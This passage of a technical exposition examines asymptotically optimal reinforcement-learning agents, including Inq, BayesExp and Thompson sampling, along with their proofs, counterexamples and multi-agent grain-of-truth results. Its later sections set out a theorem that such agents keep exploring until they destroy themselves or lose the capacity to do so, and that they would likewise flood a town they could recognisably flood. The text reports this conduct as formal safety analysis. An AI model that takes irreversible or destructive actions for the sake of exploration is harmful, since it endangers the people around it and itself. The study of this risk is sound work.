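Inq is incomputable in the universal class, but an approximate version can run when the class is a finite list of environments. Cohen and colleagues tested such a version in grids of 10×10 and 20×20 tiles, using Aslanides's software. Each grid had a single dispenser that gave reward with probability 0.75, the same as in his main test maze. They compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling, averaging results over 50 runs. The discount was γ = 0.99, and each agent planned six steps ahead with 600 simulated futures per decision.

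In the small grid all three agents did about equally well. In the large one Inq matched BayesExp, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Thompson sampling did worse because of the short planning horizon. If Thompson sampling draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away, the planner finds no reward within reach and the agent moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have unvisited tiles to investigate at the edge of the area they know.

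The tests show that curiosity about the environment is a workable exploration rule, but they have little bearing on the theorem. For γ = 0.99, the first six steps carry less than 6 per cent of the discount weight, and it takes 299 steps to reach 95 per cent. Crossing the large grid from corner to corner takes 38 steps. If each candidate environment puts the dispenser on a different tile, as in Aslanides's demonstrations, there are at most 400 candidates and so at most 8.6 bits to learn. The long expeditions on which the proof depends also played little part in the tests. An agent would complete a six-step expedition through six separate draws at most about once in 2.6 × 10^14 attempts.

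Cohen and colleagues point out that a grid also rewards any agent that keeps visiting new places. In Markov decision processes, simple methods such as ε-greedy already suffice for asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues designed Inq for environments that keep entering new states. Their example is a chatbot, whose conversation with a person never returns to the same point. Testing Inq in such an environment would show more about what it adds.

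### Horizons that grow

Inq's guarantee is stronger than BayesExp's but covers fewer discount functions. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, for example, BayesExp is weakly optimal, but the proof for Inq does not apply. That proof shows only that, for every fixed m, predictions over the next m steps become accurate. With these weights, the agent must look further ahead as it ages, say 1,000 steps at one age and 10,000 at a later one, and its horizon may grow faster than the range over which its predictions are accurate.

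Cohen and colleagues suspected in 2019 that Inq would fail with an unbounded horizon. More tentatively, they suspected that no agent with such a horizon could be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They proved neither claim and left open whether a modified Inq could succeed. The known impossibility proof for far-sighted agents doesn't settle the question because it applies only to deterministic policies.

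## Thompson sampling over all computable environments

Unlike BayesExp and Inq, which explore to gain information, Thompson sampling explores by chance. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its belief in that hypothesis, and acts for a while as if it were true. William Thompson proposed the method for bandits in 1933. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested it for general environments in 2010, but proved convergence only for finite classes and under strong assumptions. In 2016 Leike and colleagues extended the method to any countable class, including the universal class.

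### Draw, commit, repeat

The agent draws an environment ρ with probability equal to its posterior weight. It then follows ρ's optimal policy for one effective horizon, H_t(ε_t) steps, and draws again from the updated posterior. Since ε_t falls slowly towards zero, successive blocks cover a growing share of the discount weight that remains when they start.

In the two-button example with γ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.05 on the generous environment, about one draw in twenty selects that environment. The agent then presses the second button for a whole block, which is 29 steps for ε = 0.05. If the generous environment is the true one, the first press proves it, and every later draw selects it. The agent makes 19 other draws on average before this first press, which take 551 steps, whereas AIXI with the same beliefs never presses the second button. If the generous environment is false, the agent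 loses 0.5 on each of the 29 steps, because it doesn't draw again until the block ends, even though the first press refutes the hypothesis.

In a 2017 summary of their work, Leike and colleagues write that a Bayes-optimal agent averages the environments and finds the best policy for the average, whereas Thompson sampling finds the best policy for each environment and averages the policies.

The long blocks matter when the horizon grows. Suppose an agent with discount weights e^(−√t)/√t gives half its posterior weight to environments with a large reward at the end of a path. At step 10,000, a path that covers half of the remaining discount weight is about 140 steps long. An agent that drew a new environment at every step would have to draw one of these environments 140 times in a row to reach the reward, with probability about 1 in 10^42. The path gets longer as the agent ages, so the probabilities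 at all later steps sum to almost zero. An agent that commits to each draw has an even chance of following the whole path at its next draw.

The 2017 summary overstates the case when it calls such commitment "necessary for optimality". Leike's example, in which a path opens at an unknown step, shows that the agent must keep exploring for whole horizons. But Inq does this through separate random choices, at least when its horizon is bounded.

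### Why the surviving hypotheses lead to good actions

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that E[Δ_t] → 0 for every μ in the class. Unlike the results for BayesExp and Inq, their theorem places no condition on the discount function. Together with a condition on the environment, it also implies sublinear regret.

Leike gives a simple reason for deterministic environments. If the agent draws a hypothesis that predicts more reward than the true environment can give, and follows the policy that is optimal under it, the predicted reward fails to arrive and the hypothesis loses its weight. Other hypotheses predict too little reward, and following their optimal policies may never reveal the error. But the agent also draws the true environment from time to time, and then it earns more than these hypotheses allow, which rules them out. The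 remaining hypotheses have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment.

In random environments, a lower reward than expected may be due to chance, so the proof uses a statistical argument. If percepts came from the mixture ξ, the expected posterior weight of each environment after the next percept would equal its present weight. The weight would therefore be a martingale, and since it stays between 0 and 1, it would converge with probability 1. It also converges with probability 1 in the true environment μ, because ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. The limits add up to 1, so weight cannot keep shifting to new environments. For any share below 100 per cent, a finite set of environments whose weights do not tend to zero, including μ, eventually holds at least that share of the weight.

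Next, the survivors agree about the agent's own future. For each environment ν, let D_ν be the largest difference between the probabilities that ν and ξ give to any future event under the agent's policy. Let F be the average of these differences, weighted by the posterior. Then

E_μ[F] ≤ E_ξ[F]/w(μ) = (1/w(μ)) · Σ_ν w(ν) · E_ν[D_ν].

Each E_ν[D_ν] is the agent's expected prediction error when ν is the true environment. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, this error goes to zero, so F goes to zero in mean. An environment with posterior weight c has D_ν ≤ F/c, so if its weight stays at or above c, its predictions cannot keep differing from those of ξ.

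Before a draw, the agent's actual policy is a mixture of the policies it might draw. If ρ has weight c at that moment, then with probability c the agent will follow π_ρ, the optimal policy for ρ, throughout the next block. So if the predictions of μ and ρ differed by x under π_ρ, they would differ by at least c·x under the actual policy. If they differ only slightly under the actual policy, they can therefore differ only slightly under π_ρ. The same is true of π_μ, because μ is a survivor too.

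For example, suppose μ and ρ each have weight 0.1 and F is 0.0001. Then each differs from ξ by at most 0.001 about the agent's future, so they differ from each other by at most 0.002, and by at most 0.02 about π_μ and π_ρ. If the steps after the block carry 1 per cent of the weight, the values of these two policies in μ and ρ differ by at most β = 0.03. It follows that

V*_μ = V^{π_μ}_μ ≤ V^{π_μ}_ρ + β ≤ V^{π_ρ}_ρ + β ≤ V^{π_ρ}_μ + 2β.

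The middle inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy for ρ. Acting on the wrong hypothesis ρ therefore loses at most 0.06 in value. As F and ε_t go to zero, this loss does too, and the chance of drawing a non-survivor becomes arbitrarily small. The expected gap at the draws therefore goes to zero.

### Between the draws

The steps inside a block need more care. Suppose a block starts at step s, and t is a later step in it. The total discounted loss that the agent can still expect is no larger at t than at s, but the definition of the gap divides it by Γ_t, which is smaller than Γ_s. The expected gap at t is therefore at most Γ_s/Γ_t times the expected gap at s. If ε stays fixed at 0.05, each block ends as soon as 5 per cent of the weight is left, so this factor never exceeds 20 and the expected gap goes to zero at every step. (With a fixed ε, the weight beyond a single block no longer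 vanishes. But the agent may draw the same environment two, three or more times in a row, so the comparison of μ and ρ extends over as many blocks as necessary.)

If ε_t falls to zero, as in the 2016 algorithm, the factor is unbounded. The published proof instead assumes that, at any step, the agent has some chance of following the policy of any surviving environment. This holds when the agent draws an environment, but it can fail later in the block, once the agent's actions have shown that it drew a different one.

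In a small class the gap can then persist. Suppose there are only two environments, μ and ρ, and that in certain blocks the agent first chooses between A and B. A gives slightly more reward on average in μ, and B gives slightly more in ρ. After B, the last step of the block offers a button that gives 1 in μ and 0 in ρ, while ignoring it gives 1/2. An agent that draws μ chooses A, because the button is too far away to make B worthwhile, and so never reaches the button. An agent that draws ρ chooses B, reaches the button and ignores it. If the rewards for A and B are random and the differences between them shrink quickly enough from one such block to the next, the agent never finds out that μ is the true environment. It keeps reaching the button, each time with a gap of 0.05 for γ = 0.9. The universal class removes this particular difficulty because it contains a third environment, in which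 B gives the same rewards as in ρ but the button gives 1, as in μ. An agent that draws this environment presses the button and receives 1, which rules out ρ.

### A mistake that recurs forever

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, even with geometric discounting. Leike and colleagues show this with a class of environments ν_∞, ν_1, ν_2, and so on. In ν_∞, the agent starts at home, where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps it there, while "down" gives no reward and takes it to a junction. From the junction, "up" leads home without a reward, and a second "down" leads to a dead end, from which the agent needs one more unrewarded step to return home. Environment ν_k is the same until step k, after which the second "down" leads to a state with a reward of 1.

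Suppose the true environment is ν_∞. Until the agent goes down twice after step k, it has no evidence against ν_k, so ν_k keeps at least its prior weight and the agent eventually draws it. The agent then goes down twice, finds the dead end, and rules out every ν_k whose path should already be open. But infinitely many ν_k whose paths open later remain, so with probability 1 the agent makes this trip infinitely often.

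At the junction, the best course in ν_∞ is to turn back. This gives one step without reward and 1/2 at every step after that, a value of γ/2. Our agent has committed itself to a second "down", so it gets at least two steps without reward and a value of at most γ²/2. The gap is at least

(γ − γ²)/2,

which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9. It is just as large on the thousandth trip as on the first.

The trips become rarer. Let ν_∞ have prior weight 1/2 and each ν_k weight 2^(−(k+1)). After a failed trip at step 20, the remaining environments other than ν_∞ have a combined weight of about one in a million, so the agent will make about a million draws before it tries again. Because the trips become rarer, the expected gap can go to zero while the actual gap doesn't.

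The loss at the junction occurs because the agent is committed to an earlier draw. If it drew again there, it would almost certainly select ν_∞ and turn back. Leike and colleagues therefore expect Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step could be strongly optimal, given strong assumptions about the discount function. Leike adds that drawing so often would be very inefficient in practice.

### Whether the average gap vanishes

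Published accounts differ on whether the agent is weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the time-average of the gap goes to zero with probability 1, and Leike does the same in his thesis. Cohen and colleagues credit the 2016 paper with "an elegant proof" that the agent is weakly optimal in all computable environments, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* also calls it weakly optimal. Both rely on the 2016 paper, which proves only optimality in mean, and this does not imply weak optimality.

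The claim is still correct for geometric discounting if the agent keeps ε fixed, so that all blocks have the same length. The posterior and the survivors' predictions converge with probability 1, not just on average, so the gap at the draws also goes to zero with probability 1. With ε = 0.05, the expected gap at any later step of a block is at most 20 times the gap at the draw, so the expected sum of the 29 gaps in a block goes to zero. By the law of large numbers, so does the average gap over all blocks. The agent keeps making trips to the junction, but the fraction of its time spent on them goes to zero.

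When the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, a single bad draw can misdirect the agent for most of its life so far. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)) and ε = 0.05, the agent draws at steps 1, 20, 400, 8,000, 160,000 and so on. Suppose that in the true environment "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0, and that each false hypothesis ν_k differs only in that "down" pays 1 from step k on. If the agent draws ν_5000 at step 8,000, it goes down until step 160,000 and receives nothing. By step 48,000 its average gap is above 0.3.

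Each ν_k keeps its weight until the agent tests it, and infinitely many are always left, so such blocks recur with probability 1. The average gap therefore keeps rising above 0.3, and the agent is not weakly optimal in this class. This means weak optimality fails for some of the classes and discount functions that the 2016 theorem covers. The agent's expected gap still goes to zero because the probability of a bad draw goes to zero. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* informally describes the agent as testing inferior policies with diminishing frequency. That is accurate here too, but rare tests are not enough for weak optimality if each one lasts longer than all the time before it.

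### One safe arm and a hundred risky ones

Thompson sampling can give up far more reward to gain knowledge than the knowledge is worth. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit that has one safe arm, which gives a reward of 1 − ε, and n risky arms. One risky arm gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and at first each is equally likely to be the good one.

With n = 100, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, a first try at a risky arm succeeds with probability 0.01 and then raises the agent's value by 0.001. With probability 0.99 it fails and lowers that value by about 0.1. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore stays with the safe arm, and its regret over 100 steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

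Thompson sampling never pulls the safe arm, because every environment it can draw has a better one. Leike and colleagues calculate that it tries n/2 arms on average before it finds the good arm, which means a regret of about 50 over 100 steps. This assumes the agent drops an arm after one failure. If it follows each draw for a full block of 29 steps, as the algorithm requires, it tries only four arms in 100 steps and its expected regret is about 98. On average it finds the good arm after about 1,400 steps. From then on it earns 0.001 more per step than the Bayes-optimal agent, so it needs about 1.4 million steps to make up the loss.

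The agent can also miss information that is easy to get. Suppose another arm gives no reward but shows which arm is good. Pulling it once would end the search, but an agent that already knew its environment would have no reason to pull it, so no optimal policy does, and neither does Thompson sampling. BayesExp would pull it for the information. The 2017 summary reports a more general form of this criticism by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári, who found bandits in which the most efficient way to learn is to take actions that are clearly not the best. Optimistic agents have the same weakness.

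Thompson sampling doesn't explore parts of the environment that are worthless under every plausible hypothesis. BayesExp does, which Leike and colleagues think is more exploration than a reward-seeking agent needs.

A change to the prior can bring Thompson sampling close to AIXI. The slightly larger universal class contains the mixture ξ itself, so the agent can treat ξ as one more hypothesis. If the agent gives ξ a prior weight of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 in the usual way, the new mixture makes the same predictions as ξ, so the weight of ξ stays at 0.99 whatever percepts the agent receives. In 99 per cent of its draws, the agent then acts as AIXI would. Its value in ξ is about 0.01 below AIXI's, and a larger weight on ξ can make this difference as small as desired.

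The remaining 1 per cent of draws still provide enough exploration for the theorem to apply, though the exploration takes longer. In the two-button example, the agent now selects the generous environment about once in 2,000 draws instead of once in 20. With blocks of 29 steps, it finds the better button after about 58,000 steps on average. Because ξ is a survivor, AIXI's policy also becomes nearly optimal on the histories this agent produces.

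### Several learning agents at once

An agent's environment may contain other agents that are also learning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game whose rules they know. If each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, the players come to act approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

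Large classes of strategies that satisfy this condition are hard to find, because the best response to a mixture of strategies is often more complicated than any strategy in the mixture. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Let the class contain the strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The Bayes-optimal strategy for this class belongs to it. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the Bayes-optimal strategy for the enlarged class is no longer in the class.

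Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Ordinarily this would lead to a contradiction, because a program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, and then output the opposite. The reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random, with equal probabilities. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may give either answer in a tie. The class of environments that programs can compute with this oracle includes every computable environment, the Bayes mixture of the class, and environments inhabited by other agents that reason about the same class.

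Bayesian agents that don't know which game they are playing can fail to learn to play optimally, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. With suitable dogmatic priors, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads, so the first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but their priors lead them to expect worse results if they deviate from their own.

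Asymptotically optimal agents approach an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's environment belongs to the class. A player's environment consists of the game and all the other players. If it belongs to the class, the player's gap in it goes to zero in mean, so the probability that the player could gain more than ε by changing its policy also goes to zero. Thompson sampling meets the requirements, as does any other policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean in this class and computable with the oracle.

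The players learn to respond well only in situations that arise. They may have false beliefs about what would follow a move that nobody makes, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider this unavoidable in an unknown game. The equilibrium also need not be good, since two players who defect forever in the prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this work. Leike and Jessica Taylor, who worked on both this paper and the 2016 one, now say that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on unknown games. The new paper supplies that solution. When the players know the game, Bayesian agents with priors over the new class do converge. In matching pennies, agents that care almost only about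 the next round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

Wyeth and colleagues again use Thompson sampling for unknown games. The game can be one endless interaction that never repeats, and the players need not know at the start that other players exist. The prior weights must sum to exactly 1 and be computable to any desired accuracy. Universal priors often leave some probability unassigned. This does little harm to an agent that only needs the mixture, but a Thompson-sampling agent would sometimes draw no environment and have no policy to follow.

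With a suitable oracle, a program can approximate these strategies by repeatedly revising its answers. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles, which allow their self-predicting agents to consider universes that include other agents of the same kind.

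## Traps and forced exploration

Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all guarantee that the agent will eventually act about as well as it can from wherever it is. By then it may be in a very bad position, possibly because of its own exploration.

### Ruined but optimal

Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B. In world 1, if the agent presses A first, it gets a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does later. If it presses B first, it gets 0 at every step. In world 2 the buttons are swapped. The agent observes nothing before its first press, so it cannot tell which world it is in when it chooses.

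As with the two doors in the corridor, no policy does well in both worlds. An agent that presses A with probability q has an expected loss of 1 − q in world 1 and q in world 2, so it loses at least 1/2 on average in one of them, however patient it is.

From step 2 on, the gap is zero in both worlds, so every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. This is true even if the class contains only world 1 and the agent presses B knowing that it is ruinous.

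This happens because the gap compares values from the present history, which excludes any reward the agent has already put out of reach. When Lattimore and Hutter introduced the definitions, they conceded that an agent counts as optimal even if it actively follows a policy that leads into an inescapable "hell". They thought this was probably unavoidable for any learning algorithm in environments with irreversible mistakes.

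Leike and Hutter add that an agent can reach weak optimality by steering into traps, since the best policy inside a trap may be very simple. This is harder in the universal class, because an agent that has received no reward for a million steps still can't be sure it is trapped. Some computable environment fits its whole history and opens an exit later, so the agent has to keep looking for one.

### A gamble the agent cannot refuse

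So far the definition only permits ruin, but it requires ruin if we change the buttons slightly. One button is now safe and gives a reward of 1/2 at every press. The other is red, and pressing it once permanently sets the reward to 1 in the kind world and 0 in the cruel world. The two worlds look the same until the agent presses red.

In the kind world, an agent that keeps pressing the safe button has a gap of 1/2. To close this gap, it must eventually press the red button with probability 1. The percepts are the same in both worlds until it does, so it also presses red with probability 1 in the cruel world. It then gets nothing forever, when it could have had 1/2 at every step. This follows from any of the three definitions of asymptotic optimality.

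If an agent gives the kind world weight p, pressing red is worth p and the safe button is worth 1/2, so a Bayes-optimal agent presses red only if p is at least 1/2. An asymptotically optimal agent has to press red whatever it believes, even if p is one in a million. If that figure is accurate, about 999,999 out of a million such agents are ruined.

Although one press is enough to answer the question in this example, no number of presses is enough in the universal class, so the agent has to keep pressing.

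### Destroyed or incapacitated

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, who designed Inq, generalized this in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that if the true environment offers no heaven, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible. The title refers to the case where the event is the agent's destruction.

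An event is any set of infinite histories. It is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a type of situation that a program can recognise and that occurs infinitely often,
- a computable deterministic policy,
- a fixed number of steps k, and
- a fixed probability ε > 0,

such that following the policy for k steps from that situation brings about the event with probability at least ε, each time anew. For a robot that works near a cliff, the situation might be "the edge is ten metres ahead" and the policy "drive forward". The words "each time anew" matter. If a wire is either live or dead and never changes, touching it a second time adds no risk. An event that is not accessible infinitely often becomes inaccessible, in the theorem's terms.

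The No Heaven assumption requires the agent's value in the true environment to eventually stay below some fixed bound less than 1. The agent can still receive many rewards of 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that receives a reward of 0 at least once in every 50 steps never has a value above 0.9995, which satisfies the assumption. The assumption fails if rewards below 1 become ever rarer, for example if they come only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the value then approaches 1 between them.

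The assumption is mild for most real tasks. An operator could deliberately violate it by giving the agent nearly full reward forever, and the agent could then stop exploring. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that this would practically freeze the agent's policy. They also state that the known asymptotically optimal agents explore just as much without the assumption.

### Why the agent tries everything

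The theorem relies on a lemma that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows every computable course of action from it infinitely often, for any fixed number of steps.

Suppose a lamp lights up again and again, and the course of action is to press a red button while it is lit. Suppose also that, with positive probability, the agent does this exactly seven times in its life. Let ν be an environment that is identical to the true environment μ until the eighth such press, and that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. ν is computable because a program for it needs only the program for μ, a test for whether the lamp is lit, and the number eight.

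After the seventh press, the optimal value in ν is 1 whenever the lamp is lit, since heaven is one press away. But the agent never presses again, so it experiences the same things in ν as in μ, where its value stays below some bound less than 1, say 0.9. Its gap in ν is then at least about 0.1 whenever the lamp is lit, which contradicts strong optimality. The same argument rules out every other finite number of presses.

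(A stochastic agent might have some chance of pressing later, which would raise its value in ν. On runs where it never does press again, however, this chance goes to zero with probability 1, so the gap remains.)

The hidden-reward construction that defeats deterministic agents works similarly, but it requires the reward to lie within the agent's horizon. Here an induction removes this restriction. We know the agent presses once infinitely often. Suppose it completed only seven double presses. In the environment that rewards the eighth double press with heaven, each later single press would leave the agent one step from heaven. This would happen infinitely often, so the agent would eventually have to take that step. Triple presses follow from double presses in the same way, and so on. Because heaven is only one step away each time, the lemma holds for every discount function and for sequences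 of any length.

If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent carries out the dangerous k steps infinitely often. We can choose infinitely many of these attempts that don't overlap. Each destroys the agent with probability at least ε, so the chance of surviving n of them is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

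### Weak optimality and distant dangers

For weakly optimal agents, the paper replaces "infinitely often" with "regularly". A situation occurs regularly if the fraction of time steps at which it occurs stays above some positive number in the long run. By the corresponding theorem, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

The proof still works for a single press. If the lamp is lit a tenth of the time and the agent stops pressing the button for good, its gap in ν is at least 0.1 on a tenth of all steps. The average gap is then at least 0.01, so the agent isn't weakly optimal.

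The published proof is incomplete for longer sequences. It concludes that the agent is one step from heaven only finitely often, but the argument shows only that this can't happen regularly. A weakly optimal agent may make the first press infinitely often, yet so rarely that the moments after it make up a vanishing fraction of all time steps. It can then decline the second press every time, because these moments barely affect the average gap.

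We can repair the argument for dangers that are near enough. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 gets 1/2 at every step from "up" and 0 from "down", and seven "downs" in a row destroy it. In a second environment, the seventh "down" instead starts a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, to an agent that hasn't begun the run. An agent that never completed the run would fall short of the optimal value there by at least 0.03 at practically every step. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore complete the run, which destroys it in the first environment.

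The theorem as stated fails if destruction takes ten "downs" in a row. At the start of such a run, a reward of 1 on every step from the tenth "down" onward would be worth only 0.9⁹, or 0.39, which is less than the 1/2 the agent gets by always going up. A counterexample is the weakly optimal agent that explores in random bursts, with an added rule that it always goes up after nine "downs" in a row, as long as all its rewards have been 1/2 for "up" and 0 for "down". If the tenth "down" led to heaven, the rule would lower the agent's expected return only when it was already partway through such a run, which is a vanishing share of the time. The agent therefore stays weakly optimal in deterministic environments and also stays alive, although it could destroy itself at any time.

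A weakly optimal agent must therefore try the dangers within its horizon, but it does not have to try more distant ones. Strong optimality is a more demanding standard and exposes the agent to more danger.

### The arithmetic of survival

An agent might hope to escape by exploring less and less. Suppose that every exploratory act is fatal and that the agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, starting at step 2. This is the rate at which the bandit agent could pull the bad arm forever and still be strongly optimal. The chance of surviving N steps is

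(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) ⋯ (1 − 1/N) = 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 ⋯ (N − 1)/N = 1/N.

After a million steps it is one in a million, and in the limit it is zero. If the acts had been harmless, the agent would have explored only about 13 times in those million steps.

With probability 1/t² instead, each factor is 1 − 1/t² = (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², and the product is

(N + 1)/(2N),

which falls towards 1/2 and no further. Half of these agents live forever, but they are the ones that never explored at all. Even if exploration were harmless, an agent with this schedule would explore 0.64 times on average over its infinite life and, with probability 1, only finitely often. It would miss any reward that appeared after its last attempt.

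No intermediate exploration schedule avoids the problem. The agent's chance of survival stays above zero only if its exploration probabilities have a finite sum, and then it stops exploring after finitely many attempts.

An agent that is certain to die eventually may still survive for a long time. If one exploratory act in a hundred is fatal and the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it has an 87 per cent chance of surviving the first million steps, and this chance doesn't fall to one half until about step 10^30. The theorem doesn't specify when death will occur, so on its own it implies little about an agent that runs for a few years.

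The problem is worse when opportunities to explore are rare. Catt objects to exploring with probability 1/t because some features of an environment may appear only at exponentially spaced steps. If the lamp lights up at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores this way presses the button 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 time on average in its whole life. A strongly optimal agent has to press it infinitely often, so it must press with a much higher probability when the lamp is lit. Suppose a press is fatal and the agent presses with probability 1/n at the nth lighting, starting from the second. Its chance of surviving the first 20 lightings, which take about a million steps, is 1/20. Under the 1/t schedule, its chance of not pressing from the second lighting to the 20th would be over a half.

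In practice, agents may be trapped much sooner. Cohen, Catt and Hutter also ran Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in a 10×10 grid where each tile had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. An agent that steps onto ten unknown tiles has about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding a trap. This follows from the density of the traps, so the same should hold for any explorer that doesn't know where they are. The experiment illustrates the danger but does not test the theorem, which concerns behaviour in the limit.

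### What "incapacitated" covers

The paper deliberately leaves "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, or that a particular person, shown the history, would very probably say the agent had been destroyed. The theorem holds for all of these definitions because it holds for every event.

The argument depends more on the term "incapacitated", which describes an agent that can no longer bring about its own destruction. Cohen, Catt and Hutter admit that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated for this reason. But they argue that a person or an autopilot that loses this ability also loses many others. Their example is psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-harm.

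This is persuasive for an agent with broad powers in the physical world, but the formal condition also covers other cases. An agent that builds a fence it can't take down along the cliff has made the fall inaccessible without losing any reward. The condition also fixes k and ε in advance. If self-destruction required a code that grew by one digit each year, the code would eventually be too long for any fixed k, and self-destruction would count as inaccessible even though the agent could always enter the code. A danger whose probability slowly declines towards zero would also eventually count as inaccessible.

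According to the abstract of Catt's thesis, an asymptotically optimal agent will be incapacitated, "essentially it will die". The theorem is weaker, since it also allows for the agent to have become safe, but it gives no reason to expect that outcome. The agent tries everything in the meantime, and most machines are much easier to break than to make unbreakable.

The theorem also covers harm to others, because its proof does not require the agent to be the victim. If a strongly optimal agent repeatedly has a recognisable chance to flood a town, it will either flood the town or lose the ability to do so, and flooding the town may leave the agent unharmed.

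### Is the universal class to blame?

The proof depends on the agent taking strange environments seriously. Even after a thousand harmless or painful presses, it has to consider a world in which the 1,001st brings eternal reward. In the forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that the universal class includes universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this won't happen, so they can get optimal results without exploring exhaustively. Cohen answered that we are only "pretty sure" it won't, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty leave us with the same choice between forgoing knowledge and destroying ourselves.

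The reader is right about the proof, since a designer who could exclude every environment that behaves one way a thousand times and differently the next would also exclude the ones that force the agent to repeat its experiments. But Cohen's answer is stronger, because an agent can be ruined even when the class of environments is much smaller. The example of the safe button and the red button involves only two worlds, and both have fixed laws. An untested drug that might cure or kill poses the same problem if no safe experiment can distinguish the two cases.

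The problem arises because asymptotic optimality requires success in each environment separately, however improbable that environment is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump. He thought flying very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something wonderful.

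A Bayesian agent can let such questions go. In an example from the paper, one action always pays 1/2, and another pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else never pays anything. The agent gives a weight of 1/2 to "never" and a weight of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i, with steps counted from 0 and γ = 0.9. Trying the second action at step 0 succeeds with probability 0.25 and is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, more than the safe 0.5. If a try at step 100 fails, the weight of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

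102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

so the agent is better off giving up. AIXI's failure to keep exploring, which counted against it as a learner, looks sensible when exploration may be fatal. Leike and Hutter make the converse complaint about BayesExp, which has to take exploratory actions that by its own beliefs are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous.

This doesn't make Bayes-optimality the right standard. In the forum discussion, Cohen granted only that the Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than the asymptotically optimal one. That balance depends on the prior, and a dogmatic prior may lead the agent to avoid everything except a real trap.

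### What the ergodicity assumption hides

Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids these difficulties by assuming ergodicity. If the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 by following a suitable policy, every mistake is reversible, so the agent can safely try everything.

The theorem gives theorists who want positive results about optimality good reason to make this assumption, because it shows how little an agent can be expected to achieve without it. However, Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider the assumption misleading as a guide to real systems. Algorithms often still work tolerably when a simplifying assumption is false. For example, an algorithm designed for normally distributed noise usually does only slightly worse with real noise. But an algorithm designed for ergodic environments disregards irreversible failure, so it may explore in the way that is most harmful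 in a dangerous environment.

They also argue that the problem won't disappear as systems improve. The theorem applies to every agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, not only to agents in environments with finitely many visible states. If it were limited to those environments, the problem might be comparable to self-driving car crashes, which engineers can hope to reduce with better technology. The theorem's broad scope is a reason to take it seriously, although it doesn't cover a system that starts with a great deal of reliable knowledge about its surroundings.

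Ergodicity also conceals how long recovery takes. Suppose a pit gives no reward and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of getting out at each step. It escapes with probability 1, so the environment can be ergodic. But with γ = 0.9, even if the agent received a reward of 1 at every step after its escape, its value in the pit would be

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.000009.

For this agent, being in the pit is as bad as being in hell. The agent needs to know how much of the remaining discount weight will be gone by the time it recovers from a mistake, and ergodicity does not limit that amount.

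## From convergence to regret

The gap leaves out losses that the agent can no longer undo. Regret includes them, because it compares the agent with one that knew the environment from the first step. Over m steps, the regret of a policy π is

R_m(π, μ) = max_{π′} E^{π′}[r_1 + … + r_m] − E^π[r_1 + … + r_m],

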